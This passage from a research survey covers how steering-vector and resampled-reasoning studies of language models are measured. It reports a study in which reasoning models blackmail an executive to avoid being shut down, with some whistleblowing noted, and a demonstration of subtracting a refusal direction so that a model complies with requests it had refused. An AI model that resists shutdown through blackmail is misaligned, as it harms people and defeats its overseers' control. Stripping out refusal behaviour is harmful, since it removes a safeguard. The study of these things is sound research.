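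Resampling also showed that whether a proposal is "mid-trace" or "final" depends on the particular sample. When Olmo continued from mid-trace proposals without steering, it made 0.97 fewer further proposals on average than in the original traces. When it continued from final proposals, where the original traces had no further proposals, it made 0.26 on average. We would expect this if the model sometimes stops and sometimes continues from the same point. Comparing steered text with the original traces would have mixed this selection effect with the effect of steering, so the unsteered continuations are the right baseline.

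Results at one token did not always predict results for a full trace. At a strength of 1, adding the commitment direction to a single token lowered Olmo's $p_{\text{bt}}$ by 30 points. Adding the same direction at every token after a mid-trace proposal shortened the trace by 695 tokens at a strength of 0.25, but lengthened it by 3,744 tokens at 0.5 and by more than 20,000 at 0.75. Overall accuracy fell by 16 points at 0.5 and by 68 points at 0.75. Apparently, a direction that suppresses backtracking words at one position can prevent the model from finishing when it is added at every token.

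In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will be, so Cheng and colleagues also steered from the first token, at a strength of only 0.1. This shortened traces by 8 to 20% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, accuracy stayed within a point of normal, but traces were only 3 to 10% shorter.

### Rechecking without revising

Most of the backtracking in these traces did not change the answer. Depending on the model, between 84% and 89% of the traces proposed only one distinct answer. These traces proposed that answer repeatedly, on average 8.6 times for Olmo, 6.0 for Qwen and 4.7 for Distill.

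For Olmo, these averages imply that about 69% of mid-trace proposals come from single-answer traces. Even if every mid-trace proposal in the remaining traces led to a backtracking word, about half of the backtracking words that follow proposals would still occur in traces where the answer never changed. So although "wait" after a proposal usually means more text is coming, it is a poor sign that the model will reject the answer.

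A model that reaches only one answer may still have revised its work. It may have abandoned a method halfway through a calculation, before reaching any answer, or replaced a faulty step and arrived at the same result. Cheng and colleagues deliberately studied only what happens after proposals. Rechecking can also be worthwhile when it confirms the answer.

A more direct measure of revision is how often a model reaches the correct answer after proposing a wrong one, on questions it had answered correctly elsewhere. Without steering, 16 or 17% of continuations from these wrong proposals ended with the correct answer. Positive steering lowered this to between 11% and 15%, and negative steering raised it to 18 or 19%. Positive steering also made Olmo and Distill less likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which helps explain why overall accuracy changed so little. These tests used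 only 40 to 68 proposals per model, with four continuations each, so differences of two or three points could easily be noise.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, tried to distinguish different uses of "wait". They cut traces short at many points, prompted the model for an answer and tracked the probability of the correct one, which often jumps suddenly. They call a "wait" before the largest jump a *rethink* and one after it a *recall*, which typically rechecks an answer the model already has. The distinction depends only on position, so a "wait" before the jump may be a passing remark, but it still separates two uses that a simple count combines.

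Hwang and colleagues also measured the average probability of "Wait" at the start of a paragraph. In the same distilled 32-billion-parameter model, it was 15.4% in traces that ended with a correct answer and 25.8% in those that ended with a wrong one. A high count is therefore not a sign of successful self-correction. The difference doesn't show that backtracking causes mistakes, since hard questions probably lead to more of both.

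Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found internal features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Different features led to different reasoning patterns, such as starting again, recalling a fact, expressing uncertainty or double-checking. Intervening on one of these features could therefore reduce the count of "wait" while leaving most of the other patterns unchanged.

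### Removing the word

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoWait, a method that suppresses the words by giving a very low logit at every step to 17 keywords, including "wait", "but", "check" and "verify", and their variants. The keyword count therefore falls to practically zero by design, whether or not the reasoning changes.

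On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's traces became 31% shorter and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%, a gain of two correct answers in 150 attempts. Qwen3-32B's traces became 14% shorter and its accuracy fell by about two points. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid solution and checked the remaining one against both equations without using any of the banned words. Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that the method removes unnecessary checks and leaves the useful ones. But the smaller distilled Qwen3 models lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025, so the words or the checks they introduce seem to matter more in those models.

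The count can't distinguish these cases. Suppose, for example, that only "Wait" is on the word list. After proposing an answer, the model either writes "Wait" and checks its work, writes "Let me go over this" and does the same check, or ends its reasoning.

| What comes next | Normal | Steering swaps the wording | Decoder bans "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" and a check | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| "Let me go over this" and a check | 20% | 80% | 50% |
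| End of reasoning | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Both interventions cut $p_{\text{bt}}$ from 60% to zero. The steering vector changes only the wording, and the model still checks its work 80% of the time. The ban affects the reasoning because the decoder divides the lost probability among the remaining options, including stopping. A longer word list would catch the new wording under the steering vector, but a model has many other ways to introduce a check.

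The ban can therefore serve as a control for steering. Researchers could apply a steering vector in one set of traces and ban the listed words in another, then compare checks, changed answers and endings at the same keyword count. If steering had no more effect than the ban, it might be doing little beyond suppressing the words. Researchers could also add steering to the ban. Any further change in the checks could not come from the listed words, since the model can't write them with or without steering.

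Someone still has to identify the checks, and a judge model may rely on "Wait" as much as a program does. Deleting the listed words from every trace before the judge labels it would reduce this problem. One test is to insert "Wait" into sentences that don't backtrack and see whether their labels change. Even accurate labels would show only that a check took place. Determining whether the check affected the final answer requires resampling the trace with and without it.

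## Steered traits: answer letters and free text

Unlike backtracking, traits such as honesty, flattery or a willingness to accept correction have no typical words that a program can count. Researchers who steer a model towards such a trait therefore often test it on multiple-choice questions in which one answer letter stands for the trait and the other for its opposite. They measure how far the steering vector moves the model towards the trait's letter. But they usually want to change how the model answers in ordinary conversation, where there are no letters to choose from.

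### Building a vector from pairs of answers

A popular recipe is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with a set of two-option questions about one trait. A question about short-sightedness, for example, might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The researcher makes two copies of the prompt, ends one with the letter of the short-sighted option and the other with the opposite letter, and runs the model on both. In a chosen layer, the residual stream at the letter's position gives two activations, $a(x, y^+)$ and $a(x, y^-)$. The steering vector is their average difference over $N$ questions:

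$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

Both copies contain the same question, so the subtraction removes much of what the activations represent about the question's subject. The option that matches the trait is A in about half the questions and B in the rest, which should cancel out the difference between the letters. To steer the model, the researcher adds $\lambda v$ to the same layer, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength.

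### Propensity and steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested such vectors on 40 datasets, most of them sets of model-written questions about personality, opinions and attitudes to power. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Their measure of a model's propensity for a trait is the logit difference between the two answers:

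$$m(\lambda) = z_{+} - z_{-}$$

They preferred it to a probability because, as in the circuit studies, it should be closer to linear. They calculated the average propensity at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Its slope is the steerability. For these seven strengths, the least-squares formula reduces to

$$s = \tfrac{1}{14}\big[3\big(m(1.5)-m(-1.5)\big) + 2\big(m(1)-m(-1)\big) + \big(m(0.5)-m(-0.5)\big)\big]$$

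Adding a constant to every $m$ leaves $s$ unchanged. Steerability therefore measures how quickly the propensity changes, regardless of whether it crosses zero, the point where the model's preferred answer changes.

Using this score to judge a steered chatbot involves two substitutions. The logit difference replaces the letter the model would choose, and the letter replaces what the model would do in free text. Tan and colleagues defend the first by noting that A and B consistently had the two highest logits, so the conversational openings that disrupt other first-token scores did not disrupt this one. For the second, they cite earlier findings that letter scores generally correlate with open-ended behaviour, and that a response beginning with a letter usually continues in line with it. The latter finding shows only that the model elaborates on a choice it has already made, not what it would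 write if nobody offered the choice. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended text is what ultimately matters, but they found it hard to score objectively.

### Answers that move the wrong way

A dataset's steerability is the average of its examples' slopes, so a good average can hide examples that respond in opposite directions. Earlier studies mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues looked at individual examples and found that every trait had some with negative slopes, where the vector made the trait's answer less likely relative to its opposite. In several datasets, almost half of the examples were "anti-steerable" in this way.

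The answer format explained part of this. Some vectors worked better when the trait's option was A and others when it was B, although the training data were balanced. When the options were "Yes" and "No", most vectors worked better if "Yes" expressed the trait. For example, if a vector at strength 1 shifts the logit difference by 0.5 towards the trait and by 1 towards the letter B, the slope is 1.5 when B expresses the trait and −0.5 when A does. The average is 0.5, but half of the examples move away from the trait. Correcting for the model's ordinary preference between letters wouldn't help, because that changes the starting point but not the slope.

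Free-form answers have no letters, so the unreliability that letters cause may disappear. Letter scores can therefore make a steering vector look either better or worse than it is. In many datasets, however, the letters explained little of the variation.

Datasets that were more steerable in one model tended to be more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues also applied the vectors to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Steerability on these prompts correlated with steerability on ordinary ones at 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors tended to transfer less well when the added instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour, though this relationship was weak. This is a limitation because steering is meant to make models do what they normally don't.

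Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), investigates why steering is unreliable. Braun used 36 of the same datasets and the same Llama model, and compared the logit difference with and without steering on 500 test questions per dataset. Steering moved the logit difference in the wrong direction for about a third of all answers, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset.

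Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer reliably. The first is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual activation differences that were averaged to make it. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. The second is the distance between the two groups of activations along the steering direction, relative to their spread. Datasets that scored higher on either property had larger average shifts and fewer reversed answers.

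Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or examples of the trait. For the same trait, the resulting vectors sometimes had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07. No kind of prompt was clearly better than the rest, and many answers still moved the wrong way with every kind. This suggests that better prompts alone won't make the method reliable. However, this is still evidence about answer tokens, since Braun's example test prompt ends with "Answer: (", which makes the model begin with a letter, much like the prefilled answers to multiple-choice questions.

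### Doubling the score without changing an answer

Neither steerability nor the share of reversed examples measures how many answers change. For example, a model that can reply only with A or B might favour the trait's answer by 5 logits on 80 of 100 questions and the opposite answer by 5 logits on the other 20. The table compares two made-up steering vectors in this case, with answers sampled at temperature 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.9.

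| | Logit difference on the 80 | Logit difference on the 20 | Average | Answers showing the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | +5 | −5 | 3.0 | 80% |
| First vector | +9 | −6 | 6.0 | 80% |
| Second vector | +5 | +1 | 4.2 | 94.6% |

The first vector doubles the average logit difference without changing any answers. Under these settings, top-p truncation discards the less likely letter whenever the gap exceeds 2.2 logits, so every answer was certain both before and after steering. The vector strengthens preferences the model already had, and on the 20 questions where a change was needed, it moves the model slightly in the wrong direction. Without truncation, the share of answers showing the trait would rise only from 79.6% to 80.0%.

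The second vector raises the average logit difference by less than half as much but changes 14.6 answers per 100 on average. Ranking the two vectors by this measure would put them in the wrong order.

Something similar occurs in a published comparison discussed below. Steering gave the intended letter an average probability of about 65% both for a trait called self-awareness and for one-boxing, a choice in a decision-theory puzzle. Yet the model chose that letter on 80% of the self-awareness questions and 64% of the one-boxing questions.

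### Taking the letters away

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example in which the second substitution fails. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, a willingness to let people change it, under a system prompt that forbade it from ever allowing this. They then asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. Given options A and B, the steered model chose to authorise the change, but in free text it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. Each result is a single sampled response, so the example shows that answers can differ between the formats but not how often they do.

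Pres and colleagues argue that an evaluation of steering should have four properties:

- It should use open-ended generation, as in the intended application.
- It should take account of the model's confidence in the tokens it samples.
- It should allow comparisons between different traits. Counting words such as "bride" can measure steering towards weddings, but abstract traits have no such vocabulary.
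- It should compare the steered model with the unsteered one, which may already show the trait.

Another example motivates the second property. The researchers steered the model towards short-sightedness, told it in the system prompt to think long-term, and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. After "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", the steered model gave "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 39% each, and "shorter" and "short" 10% and 6%. The unsteered model had no short-sighted word among its top ten tokens. The vector therefore had an effect that didn't show in the sampled text, which continued with "latter option".

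The three short-sighted words would come up in about 59% of draws under the top-p threshold of 0.9 that Pres and colleagues used. The single sample was misleading, but drawing 50 continuations would also have revealed the change and shown whether the text after "immediate" was really a choice to take the car now.

### Scoring answers written in advance

Their own method avoids sampling. For each open-ended question, they prepare one answer that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite, then calculate how likely each is with and without steering. The log-likelihood of a prepared answer $c$ is the sum over its tokens:

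$$\log P(c \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(c_i \mid x, c_{<i})$$

The difference between the two answers' log-likelihoods extends the A/B logit difference to whole sentences. If each answer were a single letter, the two differences would be equal.

Pres and colleagues put the log-likelihoods on a common scale and focus on the answers with the most room for improvement, which are the least likely answers showing the trait and the most likely answers opposing it. The table gives the average change for the hardest quarter of each group. In both columns, a positive number is a change in the intended direction. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adjusts selected attention heads.

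| Intervention on Llama 2 7B Chat | Gain for answers showing the trait | Drop for opposing answers |
|---|---|---|
| ITI for truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA for hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA for corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA for short-sightedness | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Pres and colleagues concluded that some interventions, CAA in particular, work less well than earlier reports suggested. They also tested a suspicion from the original CAA work that steering towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) makes a model less truthful. This steering had almost no effect on the model's preference between true and hallucinated answers.

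The two columns show whether steering promotes one behaviour or suppresses the other, which a logit difference hides. The short-sightedness vector made both kinds of answer less likely, but it reduced the far-sighted answers' likelihood more, so subtracting one change from the other would show a gain of 0.03 for short-sightedness. Suppression might be enough for reducing toxic text, but a vector that generally disrupts the model could also lower every likelihood.

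Each dataset had 50 prompts, so the hardest quarter contains only about a dozen answers, and a change of 0.01 is weak evidence. The scores also cannot be converted into the rate at which the model shows the trait. That rate is the total probability of all the answers that show it. Any particular 50-word answer has a minute probability, and doubling it has no visible effect on what the model writes.

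GPT-4 wrote the prepared answers, and Pres and colleagues acknowledge that these may be unlike anything Llama 2 would write. They consider this less serious because they look only at changes between the unsteered and steered model. That removes the problem if the unfamiliar style lowers the answers' likelihood equally in both, but steering may also change the model's style. Suppose GPT-4's short-sighted answers are long and polite, while the steered Llama just writes "Now, please." Steering could make such blunt answers far more common and the polite ones rarer, and the measurement would then show a decrease in a trait that had increased. There was the same kind of mismatch in the pruned reasoning models that stopped normally on replayed solutions but looped in their own text. Using answers sampled from the tested model, with and without steering, would make the comparison more relevant,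 but a researcher with those samples could simply count how many show the trait.

### A ranking that held up

The two formats do not always disagree. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared four ways of computing a steering vector from the same activations:

- the average difference, as in CAA
- the direction in which the differences vary most
- the direction in which the activations themselves vary most
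- the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two groups

Im and Li prove that the average difference is the best choice in one specific sense. If $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the two activations for a question, the vector that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2$$

is the mean of $h_+ - h_-$. This says that adding the mean brings the activations as close as possible to their targets on average. Whether the text then changes is an empirical question.

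The tests covered seven traits on the 7B Llama chat model, with steering at layer 13 and the strength for each method chosen on separate questions. Averaged over the traits, the model chose the intended letter 75% of the time when steered with the average difference, 57% with the classifier and 53% with each of the other two methods. Every published accuracy is an even percentage, so each test probably had 50 questions, which would give a single result a standard error of 4 to 7 points. Some of the average difference's leads on individual traits are no larger than that, but it came first on all seven, and that consistency is convincing.

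Im and Li also had GPT-4 score the steered model's replies to free-form questions. They report that, across the two formats, the average difference outperformed the other methods on most tasks, so letter scores seem to be a reasonable way to choose between methods for building a vector. This is compatible with the corrigibility example. If letter scores exaggerated every method's effect by a similar amount, the methods would still rank the same, but a letter score would be a poor guide to how often the chosen vector changes a conversation.

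### Predicting what can be steered

Trying out steering vectors takes time, so it would be useful to predict from the unsteered model whether they will work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test based on the logit lens. The score $A_{\text{lin}}$ at a given layer is the fraction of prompts with known one-token answers for which the logit lens ranks the right token first. Computing it requires no training and only one forward pass per prompt.

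Billa constructed 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia", "metal" or "wood", and "even" or "odd". For each family, the steering vector was the average activation on prompts with one answer minus the average on prompts with the other. Billa measured success as the rise in the target token's probability after adding this vector to prompts whose correct answer was the other token. Each family's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest rise in probability.

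These correlations arise partly because many families had scores near zero and could hardly be steered, so a predictor could do well just by separating them from the rest. The table shows the correlations for only the families with a score above 0.1.

| Model | All families | Score above 0.1 | Families left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
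| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

With so few families, the two lowest values are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other three suggest that the score can also rank the concepts that do respond. The uniform design matters too, since the correlation was 0.18 and not significant across Billa's more varied prompt sets, such as arithmetic, geography and analogies.

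The predictor and the outcome also both depend on the unembedding matrix, because steering raises a token's probability largely when the vector, multiplied by that matrix, favours the token. Billa gives this as the explanation for the result, which is plausible. This dependence also limits the result to concepts that correspond to a token, and it is unclear which token to check with the lens for honesty or corrigibility.

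Two families did not fit the pattern. For "even" and "odd", the score was 0.27, but the vector had almost no effect because the vector did not point towards the target token. For "he" and "she", the score was 0.50, and the reported gain is 1.2 points in the main text but 15.1 points in an appendix, so the smaller figure may be an error. The main text attributes the small gain to a lack of room above the starting probability of about 40%, but there was plenty of room, since a rise of one logit would take the probability to 64%.

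The evidence from free text consists of small demonstrations. One steered two models from London towards Paris. Steering at the recommended layer made Gemma-2-2B place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer changed nothing. Another subtracted a refusal direction from a small Llama model, which then complied with requests it had refused. The predictor there was how well the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, not $A_{\text{lin}}$. Neither demonstration includes a figure for how often the text changed over repeated samples.

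Billa recommends steering at the layer with the highest score, which is usually near the end of the network. In the four transformers compared layer by layer, the scores stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers. Yet Tan and colleagues found that layer 13 of 32 was the best for shifting Llama 2's answers about traits. Steering a trait can evidently work at a layer where the logit lens can't read the answer, so a low score is no reason to rule out a layer in the middle of the network.

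The work adds to the evidence that a concept can be readable from a model's activations without being steerable. A trained probe distinguished the two groups of prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma, including layers where steering had no effect. Similarly, Braun found datasets on which a classifier separated the activations almost completely but the steering vector worked poorly.

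### Strong steering and the quality of the text

A larger $\lambda$ usually raises the average propensity. It can also damage the text, which a letter score cannot measure because it covers only one token. In Billa's refusal demonstration, a strength of 0.5 gave readable answers, but strengths of 2 and above produced repetition.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured both effects in open-ended responses. They used system prompts to instruct Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own mistakes or be dismissive of upset users, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence, meaning fluent and grammatical writing.

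At the best layers, honesty reached about 62 to 77 depending on the method, with coherence at 87 to 89. Compassion reached 71 to 78, with coherence at 87 to 95. Adding the same vector at every token severely reduced coherence at high strengths in layers after the 30th of 80. In multi-turn conversations, this uniform steering also caused much more repetition than two selective methods, which change only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary.

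Herbster and colleagues therefore chose the strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at or above 90% of the well-behaved, unsteered model's level. Without this limit, the strength with the highest trait score could be one that makes the text incoherent.

Steering can also change response length abruptly, as the length and backtracking directions did at some settings. Longer responses give a judge more chances to find the trait. Reporting the average length and the share of unfinished responses at each steering strength would show whether length could explain a higher trait score.

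### What a judge adds, and its errors

A judge model can assess things that an answer letter doesn't capture, including what a response fails to mention. In Herbster and colleagues' honesty test, each scenario comes with a record of the mistake the model has to disclose, so an evasive answer counts as dishonest even if every sentence in it is true. The same judge can score many traits with little extra work.

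But its score is another measurement with errors of its own. Suppose a judge detects the trait in a fraction $a$ of the responses that have it and wrongly reports it in a fraction $b$ of those that don't. If the true rate is $r$, the judge reports

$$q = a\,r + b\,(1 - r)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, a real increase from 20% to 60% appears as one from 26% to 58%. These constant errors shrink the effect by a fifth, and a researcher who knows $a$ and $b$ can correct for them.

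Errors that change with steering are worse. If steering makes the model sound warmer without making it more compassionate, $b$ might rise from 0.1 to 0.25. The reported rate would then rise from 26% to 38% while the true rate stays at 20%. A judge may also give an honest confession a lower trait score because it is muddled. Measuring accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't reveal these errors, so people need to label a sample of responses at each steering strength and compare the judge's errors across strengths.

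Herbster and colleagues checked their scores in several ways. They had the judge choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, which avoids the arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 but may repeat the judge's biases. They also used text embeddings to compare steered responses with those of the well-behaved model, and calculated the probability that the unsteered model assigned to the steered text. These last two checks don't depend on the judge, and they gave the same best settings as it did. However, both measure how closely the text resembles normal output, so a fluent lie could score well on either.

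## Resampled reasoning: measuring the distribution directly

Researchers can also measure the behaviour directly, without a proxy, by generating enough text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) do this for reasoning models in *Thought Branches*. They argue that a single reasoning trace is a poor basis for explaining a model's decision, because the same prompt can lead to many different traces. Even if a trace contains an argument followed by a decision, the model might have reached that decision just as often without the argument.

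The researchers instead keep a trace up to a chosen point and sample everything after it. Comparing the outcomes from two such points shows what the text between them changed.

### Replacing one sentence

The basic method comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. To measure the effect of sentence $S_i$, they generate 100 continuations from just before it, where the model writes some other sentence $T_i$, and 100 from just after it. Let $A'$ be the final answer in the first set and $A$ the final answer in the second. The importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two answer distributions:

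$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ is needed because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and those continuations don't show what happens without it. The researchers convert both sentences into embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, and keep a continuation only if the cosine similarity is below the median for their data. If 70 of the 100 new sentences resemble the old one, only 30 continuations remain, and the standard error of an estimated rate can reach 9 percentage points.

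Bogdan and colleagues tested resampling on ten mathematics questions that a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. They compared it with a measure that takes less compute, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations mattered most under the forced-answer measure, but plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more under resampling. A plan can determine a calculation that the model carries out much later, and the model has no chance to do that calculation if it must answer right after the plan.

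Two measures based on attention agreed only weakly with resampling. The attention a sentence receives from later sentences through certain heads had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the sentence's effect on later text. The change in later predictions when researchers block all attention to the sentence had a correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Sampling noise lowers all these figures, but a researcher who used either measure to choose sentences for resampling would probably miss many important ones.

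### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence may have little effect if the model makes the same point two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure *resilience*, the number of times they have to resample before the idea stops reappearing. They resample from the sentence's position and look for the closest match to that sentence in the new continuation. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they add one to the count and resample from the match. They stop when no match exceeds the threshold.

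A second importance score then uses only the continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

This condition depends on text written after the replacement, so it selects continuations partly by how they turned out. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 60% of continuations whether or not it states the plan at a particular point, but never does so without stating the plan somewhere. Continuations that never state the plan then have a blackmail rate of 0%, so the sentence gets a high score of 0.92, even though removing it from that point doesn't change how often the model blackmails someone. A high score shows that an idea is closely tied to the outcome, but not that the sentence caused it.

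### Does a wish to survive lead to blackmail?

In the main case study's scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and will have the model wiped at 5 pm. For each of four open reasoning models, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

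Many traces contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival." These had the lowest resilience of any kind of sentence in all four models, disappearing after about one to four resamples. Their importance on the second score was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that form a plan scored higher, whereas all kinds of sentence looked about equally important on the first score.

For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. Two sets of 100 samples from the same distribution would diverge by about 0.01 on average by chance, so values as small as 0.002 presumably come from pooled counts or from points where almost every continuation ended the same way.

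The selection problem tends to inflate scores, so the low score for survival statements is more convincing than the high score for plans. But the prompt still contains the news of the shutdown after the researchers remove a sentence about survival. The experiment therefore shows that stating the motive makes little difference, but the threat itself may still matter. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't treat it as definitive evidence about the models' motives.

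### Hand-written and model-written sentences

Many earlier studies edited a model's reasoning by inserting sentences the researchers had written. Macar and colleagues compared these insertions with sentences the model itself produced at the same point. They sampled many candidates and kept those that expressed an intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They also tried inserting sentences from other models and from the same model's other traces.

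Hand-written and borrowed sentences had small, inconsistent effects on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, with most changes close to zero. Resampled sentences had larger effects in a consistent direction, and some eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

A language model conditions only on the text, not on who wrote it, so the difference must come from the words. "However, that's speculative" responds to the preceding thought, which a stock phrase such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" may not do. The two groups share a general meaning but may differ in how specific they are, and the experiment does not separate the effect of specificity from the effect of how likely the model was to write them.

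The researchers also classified what happened in the next 128 characters. The table shows how often the model ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases it acknowledged the sentence and carried on.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
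| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at this point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan almost as often after hand-written sentences as after resampled ones, although its final decisions differed much more between the two. In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often. The advantage of model-written text therefore seems to depend on the task, and the model's immediate reaction to a sentence is a poor predictor of the final outcome.

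### Hints and job applications

Resampling can also show where a hidden influence enters the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave the distilled DeepSeek model MMLU questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 continuations, repeating this for every cut-off point.

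The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. They conclude that the hint slightly biases many successive choices. "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. But some of the gradual rise is inevitable, because copying more of any trace makes its final answer more likely. Repeating the test with unhinted traces that happened to end in the hinted answer would show how much the hint adds.

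In their last study, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. The prompts combined eight CVs with names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. This time the researchers generated 500 traces for each CV and name, but only one new continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" over each group. Remarks that the question was only whether to interview raised this rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one CV, noting that the applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

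Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to have more positive effects (correlation 0.25). In a separate regression without resampling, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between these groups, though the result was significant for only five of the eight CVs. The traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender, so reading them one at a time would not reveal these differences.

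With 100 continuations on each side of a single sentence, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect an effect of a few points. Pooling across sentences of the same type makes such effects measurable, but the pooled estimate describes the type, not the role of any one sentence in its trace.

### What the samples cost

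Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is how much computation it takes. The traces in the mathematics study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Resampling 100 times from every sentence of one such trace produces about 14,400 continuations, which total about 30 million tokens if each is about as long as the text it replaces.

Testing internal features is expensive for the same reason. To detect a change in a rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

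$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

completions in each condition. Power is the chance of detecting a change of that size if it is real. The table applies the formula to a behaviour that normally occurs in 20% of responses.

| Rate after ablation | Completions per condition | For 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80 | 16,000 |
| 30% | 290 | 58,000 |
| 25% | 1,090 | 218,000 |
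| 22% | 6,500 | 1.3 million |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many completions. Even these figures are too low for a screen of 200 features, since a 5% significance level would produce about ten false alarms if none of the features mattered. If we divide the significance level by 200 to prevent this, detecting a 10-point change takes about 750 completions instead of 290. Attribution, in contrast, scores all 200 features from a few passes per prompt.

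### Screening with a proxy

This is why researchers usually rank features with a proxy and generate text only for the best candidates, as in the Gemma list study, or try a steering direction at one token before applying it to full traces. If they keep 20 of the 200 features, testing them for a 10-point rise takes 5,800 completions instead of 58,000. The measured effects are unbiased as long as they come from new completions that played no part in choosing the features.

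The new completions expose features that the proxy wrongly selected, but not those it wrongly rejected, because nobody generates completions for rejected features. A feature that affects the behaviour can score low because it acts after the position where the proxy is measured, because the metric has saturated, because another component takes over when the feature is removed, or because it works through wording that the proxy doesn't cover. Researchers may therefore confirm all 20 of their candidates and still miss the most important feature.

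Testing a random sample of the rejected features helps estimate how many the proxy missed. Suppose a researcher uses another 5,800 completions to test 20 of the remaining 180 features and finds no significant effect. At 95% confidence, up to about 30 of the 180 could still produce a 10-point rise, partly because each test has a one-in-five chance of missing an effect of that size.

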